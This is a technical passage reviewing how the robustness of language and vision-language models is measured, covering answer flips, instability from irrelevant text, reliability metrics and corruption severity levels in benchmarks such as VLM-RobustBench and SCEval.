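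Qwen3-VL-8B drops 30.2 points under high upsampling and has helpful flips on only about 2% of the questions, so very little cancels out. Much more cancels out where the damage is mild. Equalisation, which spreads an image's brightness values more evenly, causes harmful flips on 2.7% of MMMU-Pro questions and helpful flips on 2.6%, averaged over the nine checkpoints. Molmo2-8B loses less than 0.1 points on MMMU-Pro on average over all settings, but in an average setting it loses about eight of the 324 questions and gains about eight others.

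### Irrelevant text before a question

Saxena and colleagues ran each checkpoint once per question and setting, so their results can't show whether a particular question flipped because of systematic damage or a near-tie. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) addressed this for text in *The Illusion of Robustness* by running every question many times.

They put about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) of meaningless text before each question and compared the answers with those given without it. The text consisted of random strings of three to eight letters, so it could not contain a clue. They tested eight models on 500 questions each from MMLU-Pro (academic multiple choice), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions with open answers) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions), and on 190 from GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science). Each model answered each question 20 times without the extra text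 and 20 times with it, twice for each of ten different texts. Most models ran with reasoning turned off, and the rest used the lowest setting available.

Instead of counting flips, Zhang and colleagues calculated how much the share of right answers changed for each question. With $\Delta_i$ for that change on question *i* and *N* questions, their measure of instability is

$$\text{instability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |\Delta_i|$$

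Gains and losses both add to this sum, whereas they cancel in the ordinary average. The second measure, worst-tail degradation, is the average loss on the 10% of questions with the largest losses. It is like the tail averages for drops, but is taken over questions instead of settings.

| MMLU-Pro | Accuracy without added text (%) | Average change (points) | Instability (points) | Worst-tail degradation (points) |
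|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

GPT-4.1's average accuracy did not change, but its accuracy on the 50 worst-affected questions fell by about 20 points. Its losses and gains can be separated in the same way as harmful and helpful flips. Its average loss is half the difference between its instability and its average change, or about 2.2 points, and its average gain is the same size. On GPQA-Diamond, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest instability, 13.6 points, but most of that was improvement, since its average accuracy rose by 8.5 points. Mistral Large 3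 had the worst tail, a loss of 53.2 points on the same questions.

Instability misses some of the flips because each $\Delta_i$ averages over the ten texts. If one text makes the model answer a question wrong and another makes it answer the same question right, the two changes partly cancel before the formula takes the absolute value.

Arithmetic mistakes made up 62% of the new errors that Zhang and colleagues examined for GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro. When asked for 22 / 2 + 9 without the added text, the model first chose 19 but corrected itself to 20 in its explanation. With the added text, it calculated 11 + 9 as 19 and kept that answer.

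### Ruling out ordinary variation

A model that picks its words partly at random gives different answers to the same question. If it gets a question right half the time, its accuracy on two batches of 20 runs will typically differ by about 13 percentage points by chance alone. Taking absolute values makes these differences look like instability, and selecting the worst tenth of the questions picks out those whose scores chance lowered the most.

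Zhang and colleagues estimated this effect by drawing two sets of results from the runs without added text and treating one set as if it came from runs with added text. Any instability between the two sets must be due to chance. They repeated this 1,000 times and subtracted the average instability from the measured values. GPT-5.5's measured worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro was 20.6 points, of which chance accounted for 10.6, leaving the 10.0 in the table.

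A second check used half of the runs to choose the worst tenth of the questions and the other half to measure the loss. A question that got into the tail through bad luck should recover in the other half. The losses persisted, and the 95% confidence interval was above zero for all 32 combinations of model and dataset. In 31 of them, the estimate was higher than the one from the sham experiments, so the subtraction probably removes too much.

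The affected questions were quite consistent within a model. On MMLU-Pro, the changes in one half of a model's runs had an average correlation of 0.73 with those in the other half, while the average correlation between different models was 0.00. A developer therefore can't use one model's list of fragile questions to predict another's. Ambiguous wording did not predict the changes. Questions on which a model was already unsure tended to change more (a correlation of 0.21), but its uncertainty did not predict whether it would do better or worse on them.

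### What changes the instability

Zhang and colleagues also tried random real tokens, web pages, and a chat history of 20 other questions with the model's answers. All three made GPT-5.4 unstable on MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA, and the chat history caused the most instability. The affected questions partly overlapped between types of text, with average correlations of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA.

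Adding just ten tokens caused measurable instability on MMLU-Pro. GPT-5.4's worst-tail degradation kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's levelled off after 100. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens had a correlation of only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000, so results from short additions barely help predict which questions will fail after a long one.

Letting a model reason before it answers makes its worst-tail degradation much smaller. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to think step by step, this degradation fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points on MMLU-Pro and from 11.8 to 7.6 on SimpleQA, where the errors are mostly false facts. Low reasoning effort made GPT-5.4 almost as stable as GPT-5.5, but raising the effort from medium to high did not reduce the worst-tail degradation of either model. The figures in the table therefore overstate the risk for people who use these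 models with reasoning turned on.

Training a model to follow instructions seems to make this problem worse. Zhang and colleagues tested published checkpoints from throughout OLMo-3-7B's training on MMLU, the older question set behind MMLU-Pro. Instability appeared gradually during pretraining, as accuracy improved. Training on example replies then raised instability substantially with little change in accuracy, and training on preferences between replies raised both. For Gemma-4-12B, instruction tuning raised accuracy from 58.5% to 78.5% but also raised worst-tail degradation from 24.5 to 40.7 points.

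These comparisons used the probability that a model gives the right option rather than repeated sampled answers. A base model may spread its probability over several options while a tuned model puts nearly all of it on one. If so, the same switch in the most likely option would change the tuned model's probability of the right option more, which might explain part of the increase.

### Bench-C and support for an answer

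A model can become less reliable without changing its answer. If it gives the right option a probability of 90% with a clean image and 60% with a blurred one, it counts as right both times, though a little more blur might make it answer wrongly. Sui and colleagues built a test called Bench-C to measure such changes in reliability.

Sui and colleagues started with 4,000 questions from six multiple-choice sets and had three small vision-language models answer them under 19 corruption types at five severity levels. A question scored zero for variation if a model chose the same option at every level, even if that option was always wrong. They kept the 1,750 questions on which all three models' answers varied at least sometimes. From these they selected those with above-average scores for variation and for novelty compared with the images and wording already chosen. This left 849 questions, or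 80,655 pairs of a question and a corrupted image, which they used to test 13 other models.

Their Robustness Alignment Score compares the probabilities a model gives the options before and after corruption. It uses two quantities. The mismatch *C* is the gap between the model's confidence in its top option and that option's correctness, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The uncertainty *S* is the entropy of the probabilities, scaled to run from 0 (all on one option) to 1 (spread evenly). With Δ for the change from clean to damaged and $[x]_+$ for *x* when it is positive and 0 otherwise,

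$$\text{RAS} = -\Delta C - [\Delta C]_+[-\Delta S]_+ - [\Delta S]_+[-\Delta C]_+$$

The first term rewards a smaller mismatch. The second adds a penalty when the mismatch grows while the model becomes more certain, and the third reduces the reward when the mismatch shrinks but the model becomes less certain. The score ranges from −2 to 1, and higher is better.

In the blurred-image example, the mismatch rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and the probabilities spread out, so the score is −0.30. If a model instead goes from a right answer at 50% confidence to a wrong one at 80%, and its uncertainty falls by 0.2, the mismatch again rises by 0.3, and the extra penalty of 0.06 brings the score to −0.36. The formula therefore penalizes a weakened right answer almost as much as a new, confident error, though few users would consider the two similarly bad.

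Over all 13 models, the results divide into four groups. The last column multiplies each group's share by its average score:

| Clean answer → damaged answer | Share of pairs (%) | Average RAS | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 39.9 | −0.019 | −0.008 |
| Right → wrong | 12.0 | −0.709 | −0.085 |
| Wrong → right | 4.8 | +0.462 | +0.022 |
| Wrong → wrong | 43.2 | −0.021 | −0.009 |

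Flips account for almost four fifths of the total of −0.080, so the score ranks models much as the accuracy drop does. Eight of the 13 models have the same rank on both, and none moves by more than two places. Falcon2-VLM has the smallest drop (4.0 points) but comes third on the score, and mPLUG-Owl3 moves from third to first. Qwen2.5-VL comes last on both, although it still answers the most damaged questions correctly. Answers that stay right lose only about 1.9 percentage points of confidence on average.

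The breakdown is more informative than the single score and helps explain Sui and colleagues' finding that mild corruption can raise accuracy while the support for the answers gets worse. Every model loses accuracy on average over all corruptions and levels, by 4.0 to 11.5 points, so these gains must occur only under some conditions. But for nine of the 13 models, more than 90% of the 95 combinations of corruption and level lowered the score on questions the model had first got right and raised it on those it had first got wrong. Accuracy can then rise because a few extra right answers outnumber the lost ones, even though most of the model's good answers become less well supported.

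Counting only changes between right and wrong also misses some instability. The models changed their chosen option in about 24% of the pairs, but they changed between right and wrong in only 17%. In the other 7%, a model switched from one wrong option to another.

Sui and colleagues chose questions whose answers were likely to change, so these percentages are not failure rates that users should expect. If the 3,151 questions they left out never had a harmful flip, the rate over all 4,000 would be 2.6% instead of 12.0%. Some of them surely did, so the rate for the full set is probably between the two. Even that rate would not describe actual use, because Sui and colleagues balanced the original 4,000 by source and type of task, not by what people ask. They present Bench-C as a way to diagnose failures rather than estimate how common they are.

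### Near-identical requests and repeated runs

Someone who relies on a model for a task usually needs it to succeed every time, including when they word the request a little differently. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, propose a measure called reliable@k for this. A test case consists of *k* closely related requests, and a model gets credit only if it handles all of them:

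$$\text{reliable@}k = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if all } k \text{ replies pass}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The published score is the average over test cases, and so an average of each question's worst case.

The test extends IFEval, a set of 541 requests with conditions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. Each request has ten versions. Some reword the request, some add a harmless extra condition, and others slightly change the condition or the task, such as asking for about 450 words instead of at least 400. The last kind isn't strictly a corruption, because the right reply changes too.

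Dong and colleagues tested 46 models. GPT-5 was the most reliable, but its score fell by 18.3%, from 95.9% on IFEval to about 78% for all ten versions. The score of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, fell by 61.8%. The ranking also changed, and Gemma-3-27B moved up from 17th on ordinary accuracy to 7th.

Part of this fall comes from requiring the model to pass all ten versions. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% probability of passing each version and its failures were independent, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time. Its actual score is higher, presumably because its failures are concentrated in the same test cases. A drop from accuracy to reliable@10 therefore doesn't by itself show that rewording hurts a model. Showing that would also require the model's average accuracy on the new versions.

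A related measure, pass^k, keeps the request the same and runs it *k* times. Dong and colleagues credit it to Yao and colleagues (2025). If a model has a probability $p_j$ of succeeding on request *j* in one run, and there are *J* requests, the chance that all *k* independent runs succeed is on average

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{J}\sum_j p_j^{\,k}$$

Two models can both have 90% accuracy but fail in different ways. One always succeeds on 90 requests out of 100 and always fails on the other ten, while the other succeeds nine times out of ten on every request. On pass^8, which counts a request as passed only if all eight attempts succeed, the first scores 90% and the second 43%. The first is much easier to use safely, since its owner can learn which requests to avoid. But a model that always gives the same reply to the same request will have the same pass^k for every *k*, even if a small change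 to the request would make it fail. A high pass^k is therefore no substitute for testing damaged or reworded inputs.

### Rare failures on nearly solved tests

When a model answers almost everything correctly, helpful flips can hide very little, but failures become too rare to count. Estimating a failure rate *p* with a standard error of *ε* takes about

$$n \approx \frac{p}{\varepsilon^2}$$

answers when *p* is small. For a model that fails once in 100,000 questions, getting the standard error down to a tenth of that rate takes ten million answers. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, reduce the number by looking harder where failures are likely.

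One study used school maths problems with blanks for the names and numbers, giving about 100,000 versions of each problem. To separate lasting weaknesses from random slips, it had a model answer each version several times and counted a failure only when the majority vote was wrong or tied. The failures were highly concentrated. On a problem about how many golf balls are blue, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b (at low reasoning effort) occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In one case, the model calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

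The search starts by filling in the blanks at random. It then raises the probability of the values that appeared in failures, draws new versions, and repeats. This finds many more failures than random testing would, so the final estimate has to correct for the uneven sampling:

$$\text{estimated failure rate} = \frac{w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_n f_n}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of versions drawn, and $f_i$ is 1 if the model fails on the *i*-th version and 0 if it succeeds. The weight $w_i$ is that version's probability under random filling divided by its probability under the new sampling. If the search draws a version ten times as often as random filling would, each failure on it counts a tenth as much. Kim and colleagues also mix in some randomly filled versions so that no single failure gets a very large weight.

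In the best case, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on one problem, the method needed 156 times fewer answers than random testing for the same precision. The reduction depends on how concentrated the failures are. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on another problem, it was 3.7-fold with a vote over four answers and 16-fold with a vote over sixteen.

On that same problem, gpt-oss-20b failed in 0.025% of cases and Qwen2.5-Math-7B in 0.061%. Both would score above 99.9% on an ordinary test, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B fails 2.4 times as often. The "five nines" of the title (99.999% accuracy) remain a goal, since most of the measured failure rates were between 0.01% and 0.1%. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem where failures were too rare to estimate. Their rates also assume that every way of filling in the blanks is equally common.

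The same method could search a corruption benchmark, with the corruption type, its strength and the kind of question as the blanks. The search would probably find upsampling and the elastic transform quickly, because they cause so many of the failures in VLM-RobustBench. It would be less efficient at finding a failure that needs a particular combination, such as heavy blur on a question about small print, because it adjusts each blank's probabilities separately.

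## What a severity level means and how to report it

In VLM-RobustBench, low-severity glass blur lowers MMBench scores by an average of 8.1 points across the nine checkpoints. High-severity darkening, which cuts every pixel to a tenth of its brightness, lowers them by only 1.6 points. Saxena and colleagues call this the "severity paradox" and conclude that how damaged an image looks only weakly predicts how hard it is for a model.

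The exact size of the gap is uncertain because Saxena and colleagues report elsewhere that the Qwen3-VL family loses 3.99 points under high darkening, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 1.6 over all nine checkpoints. But a drop can't exceed the rate of harmful flips, which averages 4.2% under high darkening, so low glass blur still causes a drop at least about twice as large.

### Three scales with one name

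"Severity" can mean the transform parameter that a tester sets, the accuracy a model loses, or the effect on people, measured by how damaged the result looks to them or how often they can still answer a question about it. Benchmarks set the parameter and measure the accuracy loss, but they seldom measure the effect on people.

| Corruption in VLM-RobustBench | Parameter | Low | Mid | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
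| Darkening | brightness multiplied by | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Gaussian blur | radius in pixels | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Glass blur | width of the smoothing (sigma) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Elastic transform | size of the distortion (alpha) | 30 | 80 | 180 |
| JPEG compression | quality setting | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Solarising | inverts pixels brighter than (of 255) | 200 | 128 | 64 |
| Text overlay | font size in pixels | 24 | 48 | 72 |
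| Upsampling | scale | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |

Each row runs from weaker to stronger, but the levels aren't matched across rows, so "low" means only the weakest of the three strengths chosen for that corruption. Saxena and colleagues describe their levels as calibrated for vision-language models and visually ordered, but they don't explain how they calibrated them and report no human ratings. Their results show that a corruption labelled "low" can reduce performance more than another labelled "high". They didn't measure visible damage, so the results can't show that it predicts the drop in performance poorly.

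The same parameter value can also affect different images very differently. A 60-pixel border or a 2.5-pixel blur affects a thumbnail far more than a large photograph. Solarising at the low setting inverts only pixels brighter than 200, so it leaves a night scene almost untouched but turns the white background of a chart black. At low severity, solarising is the second most harmful corruption on MMBench for most of the checkpoints.

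People and models probably differ in their response to darkening. Multiplying brightness by 0.1 squeezes 256 values into about 26, so the picture looks nearly black, but the pixel values still preserve the outlines. A product that screens incoming pictures by eye, or with a filter built to match human judgement, would reject the dark picture and might let the slightly frosted one through.

Comparing "low" across corruptions requires a common scale. A tester could choose each parameter so that people lose the same amount of accuracy, say five points, under every corruption at a given level. A model that lost much more under one corruption would then have a weakness that people don't share. A tester could also set the levels by frequency, so that "high" means damage as bad as the worst one in a hundred uploads. Setting them by a reference model's accuracy loss would be easy, but that model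 would then lose the same amount under every corruption by construction.

### Worst@Low and Benign@Low

Saxena and colleagues use two measures for mild damage. Worst@Low is the largest drop over the 42 low-severity settings, and Benign@Low is the share of those settings that cost no more than one point:

$$\text{Worst@Low} = \max_k d_{k,\text{low}} \qquad \text{Benign@Low} = \frac{\#\{k : d_{k,\text{low}} \le 1\}}{42}$$

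Here $d_{k,\text{low}}$ is the drop under corruption type *k* at low severity. The on/off transforms are left out because they have no levels.

| Checkpoint | MMBench Worst@Low | The same without glass blur | MMBench Benign@Low (%) | MMMU-Pro Worst@Low | MMMU-Pro Benign@Low (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 7.0 | 4.5 | 88.1 | 2.8 | 95.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.3 | 5.9 | 73.8 | 5.2 | 85.7 |
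| Qwen3-VL-30B | 6.1 | 6.1 | 88.1 | 7.4 | 59.5 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.8 | 7.3 | 64.3 | 5.6 | 76.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 9.6 | 8.1 | 71.4 | 5.6 | 45.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 9.5 | 5.3 | 88.1 | 5.9 | 85.7 |
| Molmo2-4B | 7.4 | 5.5 | 78.6 | 4.3 | 92.9 |
| Molmo2-8B | 6.3 | 4.6 | 90.5 | 4.0 | 90.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10.7 | 3.6 | 69.0 | 9.0 | 28.6 |

The third column comes from the published lists of each checkpoint's five worst corruptions. On MMBench, glass blur is the worst low-severity corruption for every checkpoint except Qwen3-VL-30B, which loses slightly more to solarising. On MMMU-Pro, it is the worst or tied for worst for all nine. Worst@Low therefore measures almost entirely how much a model loses to glass blur at one setting. Without glass blur, Gemma moves from second-worst to best on MMBench, and Qwen3-VL-30B moves from best to third-worst.

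Worst@Low is still worth reporting, since the damage most users encounter will be mild. But it depends on the label "low" being right for every corruption on the list. If a tester had labeled the same glass blur "mid", Gemma's score would have fallen from 10.7 to 3.6 without any change in its answers.

Benign@Low depends less on any one corruption, but heavily on its one-point limit. On MMMU-Pro, a setting counts as benign if the model loses no more than three of the 324 questions. Qwen3-VL-4B meets this limit in 40 of the 42 settings and Gemma in only 12. Settings in which a model improves also count as benign. If the clean run scores high or low by chance, many settings can cross the limit together.

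### Does the drop grow with the level?

If higher levels are harder, a model's drop should grow from low to mid to high. Saxena and colleagues check this for each checkpoint *m* and corruption type *k*. A violation occurs when the drop shrinks at either step:

$$\text{violation rate} = \frac{\#\{(m,k) : d_{\text{low}} > d_{\text{mid}} \ \text{or}\ d_{\text{mid}} > d_{\text{high}}\}}{9 \times 42}$$

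The violation rate is 30.2% on MMBench (114 of 378 combinations) and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro (212 of 378). If the three drops came in random order with no ties, five of the six orders would contain a violation, so the rate would be 83%. The levels on MMMU-Pro therefore order the drops somewhat better than random labels would.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the order of the drops matches the order of the levels. With three levels and no ties, it is

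$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{3}(r_i - i)^2$$

where $r_i$ is the rank of the drop at level *i*, with 1 for the smallest. The only possible values are 1 for the expected order, 0.5 and −0.5 for partly reversed orders, and −1 for a complete reversal. The average is 0.71 on MMBench and 0.34 on MMMU-Pro. On MMBench, the severity level is thus a fairly good guide within a single corruption type. The average drop there also rises steadily with the level.

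Neither measure accounts for the size of a violation. A corruption that lowers the score by 0.4 points at mid severity and 0.2 at high counts as one violation, and so does glass blur for Gemma, which lowers it by 10.7 points at low severity and 5.5 at high. On MMMU-Pro, the average drop grows only from about one question at low severity to about five at high, so a one-question difference can easily reverse the order. (Whether such reversals would recur with other questions is a matter of sampling error.) A better version would count only reversals above a stated size, such as two points.

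How ties are counted also affects the rate. Saxena and colleagues exclude them in their definition, but describe the published rate as the share of cases where the drop "does not strictly increase", which would include them. With only 324 questions and many drops near zero, ties must be common on MMMU-Pro.

Both measures compare levels of the same corruption, so they can't detect the mismatch between glass blur and darkening. A benchmark could have no violations and still include a "low" blur that reduces performance more than every "high" colour change. Violations suggest that the levels of one corruption are out of order for a model, while a mismatch between corruptions may mean only that nobody put them on a common scale.

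### Glass blur

Glass blur hurts most at its lowest level in nearly every case:

| MMBench drop under glass blur (points) | Low | Mid | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 10.7 | 8.2 | 5.5 |
| InternVL3.5 family | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-VL family | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Molmo2-4B | 7.4 | 5.7 | – |
| Molmo2-8B | 6.3 | 6.7 | – |

The two Molmo2 models average 6.1 points at high severity. From low to mid severity, the drop shrinks for all nine checkpoints on MMMU-Pro and for all but Molmo2-8B on MMBench. Such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

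Saxena and colleagues suggest that the cause is how these models process images. Most of them cut a picture into small square patches and convert each patch into numbers. Glass blur rearranges nearby pixels, so the patches no longer resemble the ones in the training data. This could explain why glass blur is harmful, but not why the harm shrinks as the severity level rises.

The parameter list suggests a possible reason. Glass blur moves pixels a short distance and then smooths the result, but the list gives only one number for it, the width of the smoothing. If the pixels move equally far at every level, a higher level only smooths the same scrambled pixels more. The low-severity version would then be the most jagged, and the high-severity version would be closer to an ordinary blur. Ordinary blur does little harm in this benchmark. Gaussian blur is not among the five worst high-severity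 corruptions for any checkpoint on either question set.

This is only a hypothesis, since the list may omit a second parameter that does change. ImageNet-C's definition wouldn't settle this, because VLM-RobustBench uses its own strengths. A direct test would fix the smoothing and vary how far the pixels move, then do the reverse. If the hypothesis is right, the glass-blur violations mean the levels are mislabelled, and "low" glass blur should not count as mild damage.

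### Upsampling

Upsampling causes the largest drop on MMBench for all nine checkpoints, but Saxena and colleagues describe it only by its scale and the word "interpolation". Enlarging a picture sixfold with smooth interpolation removes no content, and a person would see the same picture at a larger size, but the models' scores fall by 26 to 34 points.

Two possible explanations don't fit the results well. The first is that the models handle very large images badly, perhaps by cutting them into too many pieces or shrinking them crudely. The drops should then differ between families that process large images in different ways, but all nine are fairly similar. The second is that the program shrinks the picture before enlarging it, which would destroy fine detail. But downsampling, which reduces a picture to 15% of its width at the high level, lowers scores by only 5 to 10 points.

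The program might also crop the enlarged picture back to its original size. The remaining part would then cover 44%, 11% and 3% of the original area at the three levels, which would fit the steep growth in losses from level to level. The published description doesn't mention cropping, so this is only a possibility. But if it were true, many questions would be about objects no longer in the picture, and the benchmark's largest failure would be little evidence of sensitivity to resizing. The output image's size in pixels would probably be enough to distinguish between these explanations.

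### SCEval

Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe their levels in more detail in *Modality Fault Lines*, and they had people check the damaged inputs. Their test, SCEval, has 273 multiple-choice questions from three existing sets, Social-IQ (100), OmniBench (77) and VALOR (96). Each question comes with sound and either an image or up to eight video frames. Kang and colleagues tested 14 models, including six versions of Google's Gemini and eight open or openly accessible models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest clean accuracy, 84.2%.

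SCEval applies 14 types of corruption, four to text, seven to images and three to sound. Each type has severity levels 10, 30, 50 and 70. For six types, the level is a percentage, such as the share of words deleted, of the image covered or of the sound muted. For the other eight, it stands for a parameter in other units, so level 70 means a blur 35 pixels long for one type and 30% of normal brightness for another.

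The two benchmarks use some of the same image corruptions, which allows a comparison of their levels:

| Corruption | VLM-RobustBench (low, mid, high) | SCEval (10, 30, 50, 70) |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness multiplied by | 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 |
| Gaussian noise, as a share of the brightness range | 0.02, 0.06, 0.10 | 0.06, 0.16, 0.25, 0.35 |
| Image size multiplied by | 0.75, 0.35, 0.15 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 |

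SCEval's strongest darkening corresponds only to "mid" in VLM-RobustBench. SCEval's noise, however, is stronger, and the "high" level in VLM-RobustBench falls between SCEval's two lowest levels. (SCEval's noise values are 15 to 90, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and the table converts them.) Saxena and colleagues conclude that models often handle noise well, while noise is the most damaging of SCEval's 14 corruptions, with an average loss of 11.4 points at level 70. The models and questions also differ, but SCEval's stronger noise probably explains much of this apparent disagreement.

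The choice of parameters also affects SCEval's comparison of text, images and sound. Kang and colleagues fit a straight line to accuracy against the level number and find that accuracy falls most steeply for text in all 14 models. For Gemini 3 Flash, it falls by 0.16 points per unit of severity for text, 0.08 for sound and 0.04 for images. But one unit can mean a hundredth of the words in a text or about half a pixel of blur in an image. Doubling the strength of the image corruptions at every level would probably steepen the slope for images, even if the models stayed the same.

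### Damage to people and damage to models

An outside annotation team judged whether each damaged image and sound clip in SCEval was still interpretable. Their rejections are a rough measure of damage as people see it:

| SCEval, level 70 | Versions rejected by annotators (%) | Average drop of the 14 models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Covering part of the picture | 82.7 | 3.0 |
| Muting part of the sound | 55.6 | 7.5 |
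| Darkening | 51.6 | 1.3 |
| Removing part of the sound | 47.5 | 7.2 |
| Motion blur | 11.2 | 2.4 |
| Noise | 2.4 | 11.4 |
| Lower resolution | 1.4 | 0.8 |

The annotators could make out nearly all of the noisy pictures, but noise reduced the models' accuracy more than anything else did. This is better evidence than the comparison of glass blur and darkening that different things are hard for people and for models, because that comparison included no human judgments.

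The low drops at the top of the table are less trustworthy because Kang and colleagues excluded the rejected versions from the scores, so the models were tested only on pictures that people could still interpret. VLM-RobustBench has no such filter, so it offers a partial check for darkening. At the same 30% of normal brightness, the Qwen3-VL family loses only 0.23 points on MMBench, while SCEval's annotators rejected about half of the pictures. This suggests that darkening does affect people more than models.

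### Light and heavy damage to text

In SCEval, light damage to the text appears to hurt models more than heavy damage when the image is also very noisy. All 14 models did worse with 30% of the words missing than with 70% missing, by between 0.48 points (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 3.61 points (Baichuan-Omni-1.5). Kang and colleagues suggest that a model may keep relying on text that is only slightly damaged and turn to the image when the text is obviously broken, but they note that the result doesn't establish this mechanism.

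Their full results for four models make the explanation doubtful:

| Accuracy (%) | 30% of words deleted, light noise | 70% deleted, light noise | 30% deleted, heavy noise | 70% deleted, heavy noise | 70% deleted, clean image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.1 | 76.5 | 76.6 | 77.8 | 72.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.6 | 72.5 | 70.1 | 71.4 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 68.0 | 70.4 | 63.0 | 65.9 | 64.1 |
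| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 63.8 | 66.5 | 63.5 | 65.1 | 63.1 |

All four models also do better with more words missing when the image noise is light (level 30, versus level 70 for heavy noise), so the reversal doesn't require a badly damaged image. The last two columns show a larger anomaly. With 70% of the words missing, adding heavy noise to the image raises every model's accuracy by 1.8 to 5.2 points. The runs with combined damage probably differed from the others in some further way, such as which words the program deleted or which answers counted, since it is hard to see how the extra noise could help. Until someone explains this anomaly, the gap between light and heavy text damage is weak evidence about how models weigh text against images.

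For corruptions with a random element, such as deleting words or adding noise, SCEval uses up to three random versions of each input. The main score is their average. Kang and colleagues also report the worst-variant accuracy, which is the lowest of the three versions' scores over the whole test:

$$\text{worst-variant accuracy} = \min_r A_r$$

With 70% of the words deleted, Gemini 3.1 Pro averages 72.6% across three versions of the test and scores 70.2% on the worst one. Kang and colleagues describe such gaps as about two points or less, but seven of the twelve they list are larger, up to 2.6 points. This is a mild kind of worst case because there are only three versions, and the worst is chosen by its score on the whole test.

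### Discarded and unanswerable questions

SCEval's annotators kept 95.6% of the image and sound versions at level 10, 87.1% at level 30, 75.3% at level 50 and 63.9% at level 70, so each point on a severity curve covers a different set of questions. The questions that remain at the higher levels are probably easier, because a mostly covered picture can be interpreted only if the important part is visible.

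Gemini 3 Flash's results show how misleading such a curve can be. Its accuracy is 80.95% on clean images and 80.80%, 80.68%, 80.88% and 80.33% at the four levels of covering, so it barely changes even when 70% of the image is covered. But the last score is based on only about 144 of 831 versions, because the annotators rejected the rest. If the model guessed at random among four options on the rejected versions, its accuracy over all 831 would be about 35%.

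Both figures are legitimate, but they answer different questions. The 80% describes the model on pictures that a person could use. The 35% would be closer to what users get if they really send pictures with 70% hidden and nobody screens them. Kang and colleagues treat the results for the four corruptions with the most rejections as a lower limit on the loss of accuracy, and report the other ten separately. Their average drop is 5.3 points for those ten and 4.7 for the four, so the filter at least doesn't create the overall drop. (Bench-C has the opposite bias, since Sui and colleagues selected questions whose answers changed between levels.)

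Keeping every version can leave in questions that corruption has made impossible to answer. *Enhancing Vision Language Corruption Robustness using Cross-Distribution & Prompted Denoisers* addresses this by measuring human accuracy on the corrupted inputs. People answered about 80% correctly when both the image and the question were corrupted, which the paper treats as a drop of roughly 20 points. That would be right only if people scored 100% on the uncorrupted questions, and they rarely do. In SCEval, they scored 96.7%.

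Kang and colleagues went further. Annotators answered each damaged question without seeing the answer key, and only afterwards judged whether the official answer was still defensible. The models could then be compared with people on the questions that remained valid:

| Most damaging condition for | People's accuracy on all audited items (%) | Official answer still valid (%) | People's drop on valid items (points) | Models' drop on valid items (points) |
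|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 90.5 | 94.7 | 1.8 | 10.7 |
| Images | 87.3 | 92.4 | 2.2 | 11.0 |
| Sound | 89.6 | 95.1 | 1.5 | 7.0 |
| Text and images | 80.4 | 88.5 | 3.2 | 12.0 |
| All three | 76.2 | 84.8 | 4.6 | 15.5 |

With all three inputs damaged, people's accuracy was 20.5 points lower than on clean inputs. On the valid items they lost just 4.6, so most of their loss came from questions that the damage had spoiled. The models lost 15.5 points on the valid items, 10.9 more than people did. This excess drop,

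$$\text{excess drop} = \text{models' drop} - \text{people's drop},$$

is the nearest thing here to a severity scale that people and models share. It is probably a little too high, because Kang and colleagues chose these conditions for being hard on models. Choosing the conditions that were hardest for people would have narrowed the gap.

### Publishing severity levels

A benchmark should be published with every parameter of every corruption and the image size before and after. For glass blur, this includes how far the pixels move, and for upsampling, whether the program trims the result. Publishing the code is safest, since a word like "interpolation" covers several methods. In a report, "brightness × 0.3" is a better label than "mid", because another benchmark may use the same value for its maximum severity.

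Results should be reported separately for each corruption and level. An average over levels can accompany the full curve but should never replace it, since it can make corruptions as different as glass blur and zoom blur look alike.

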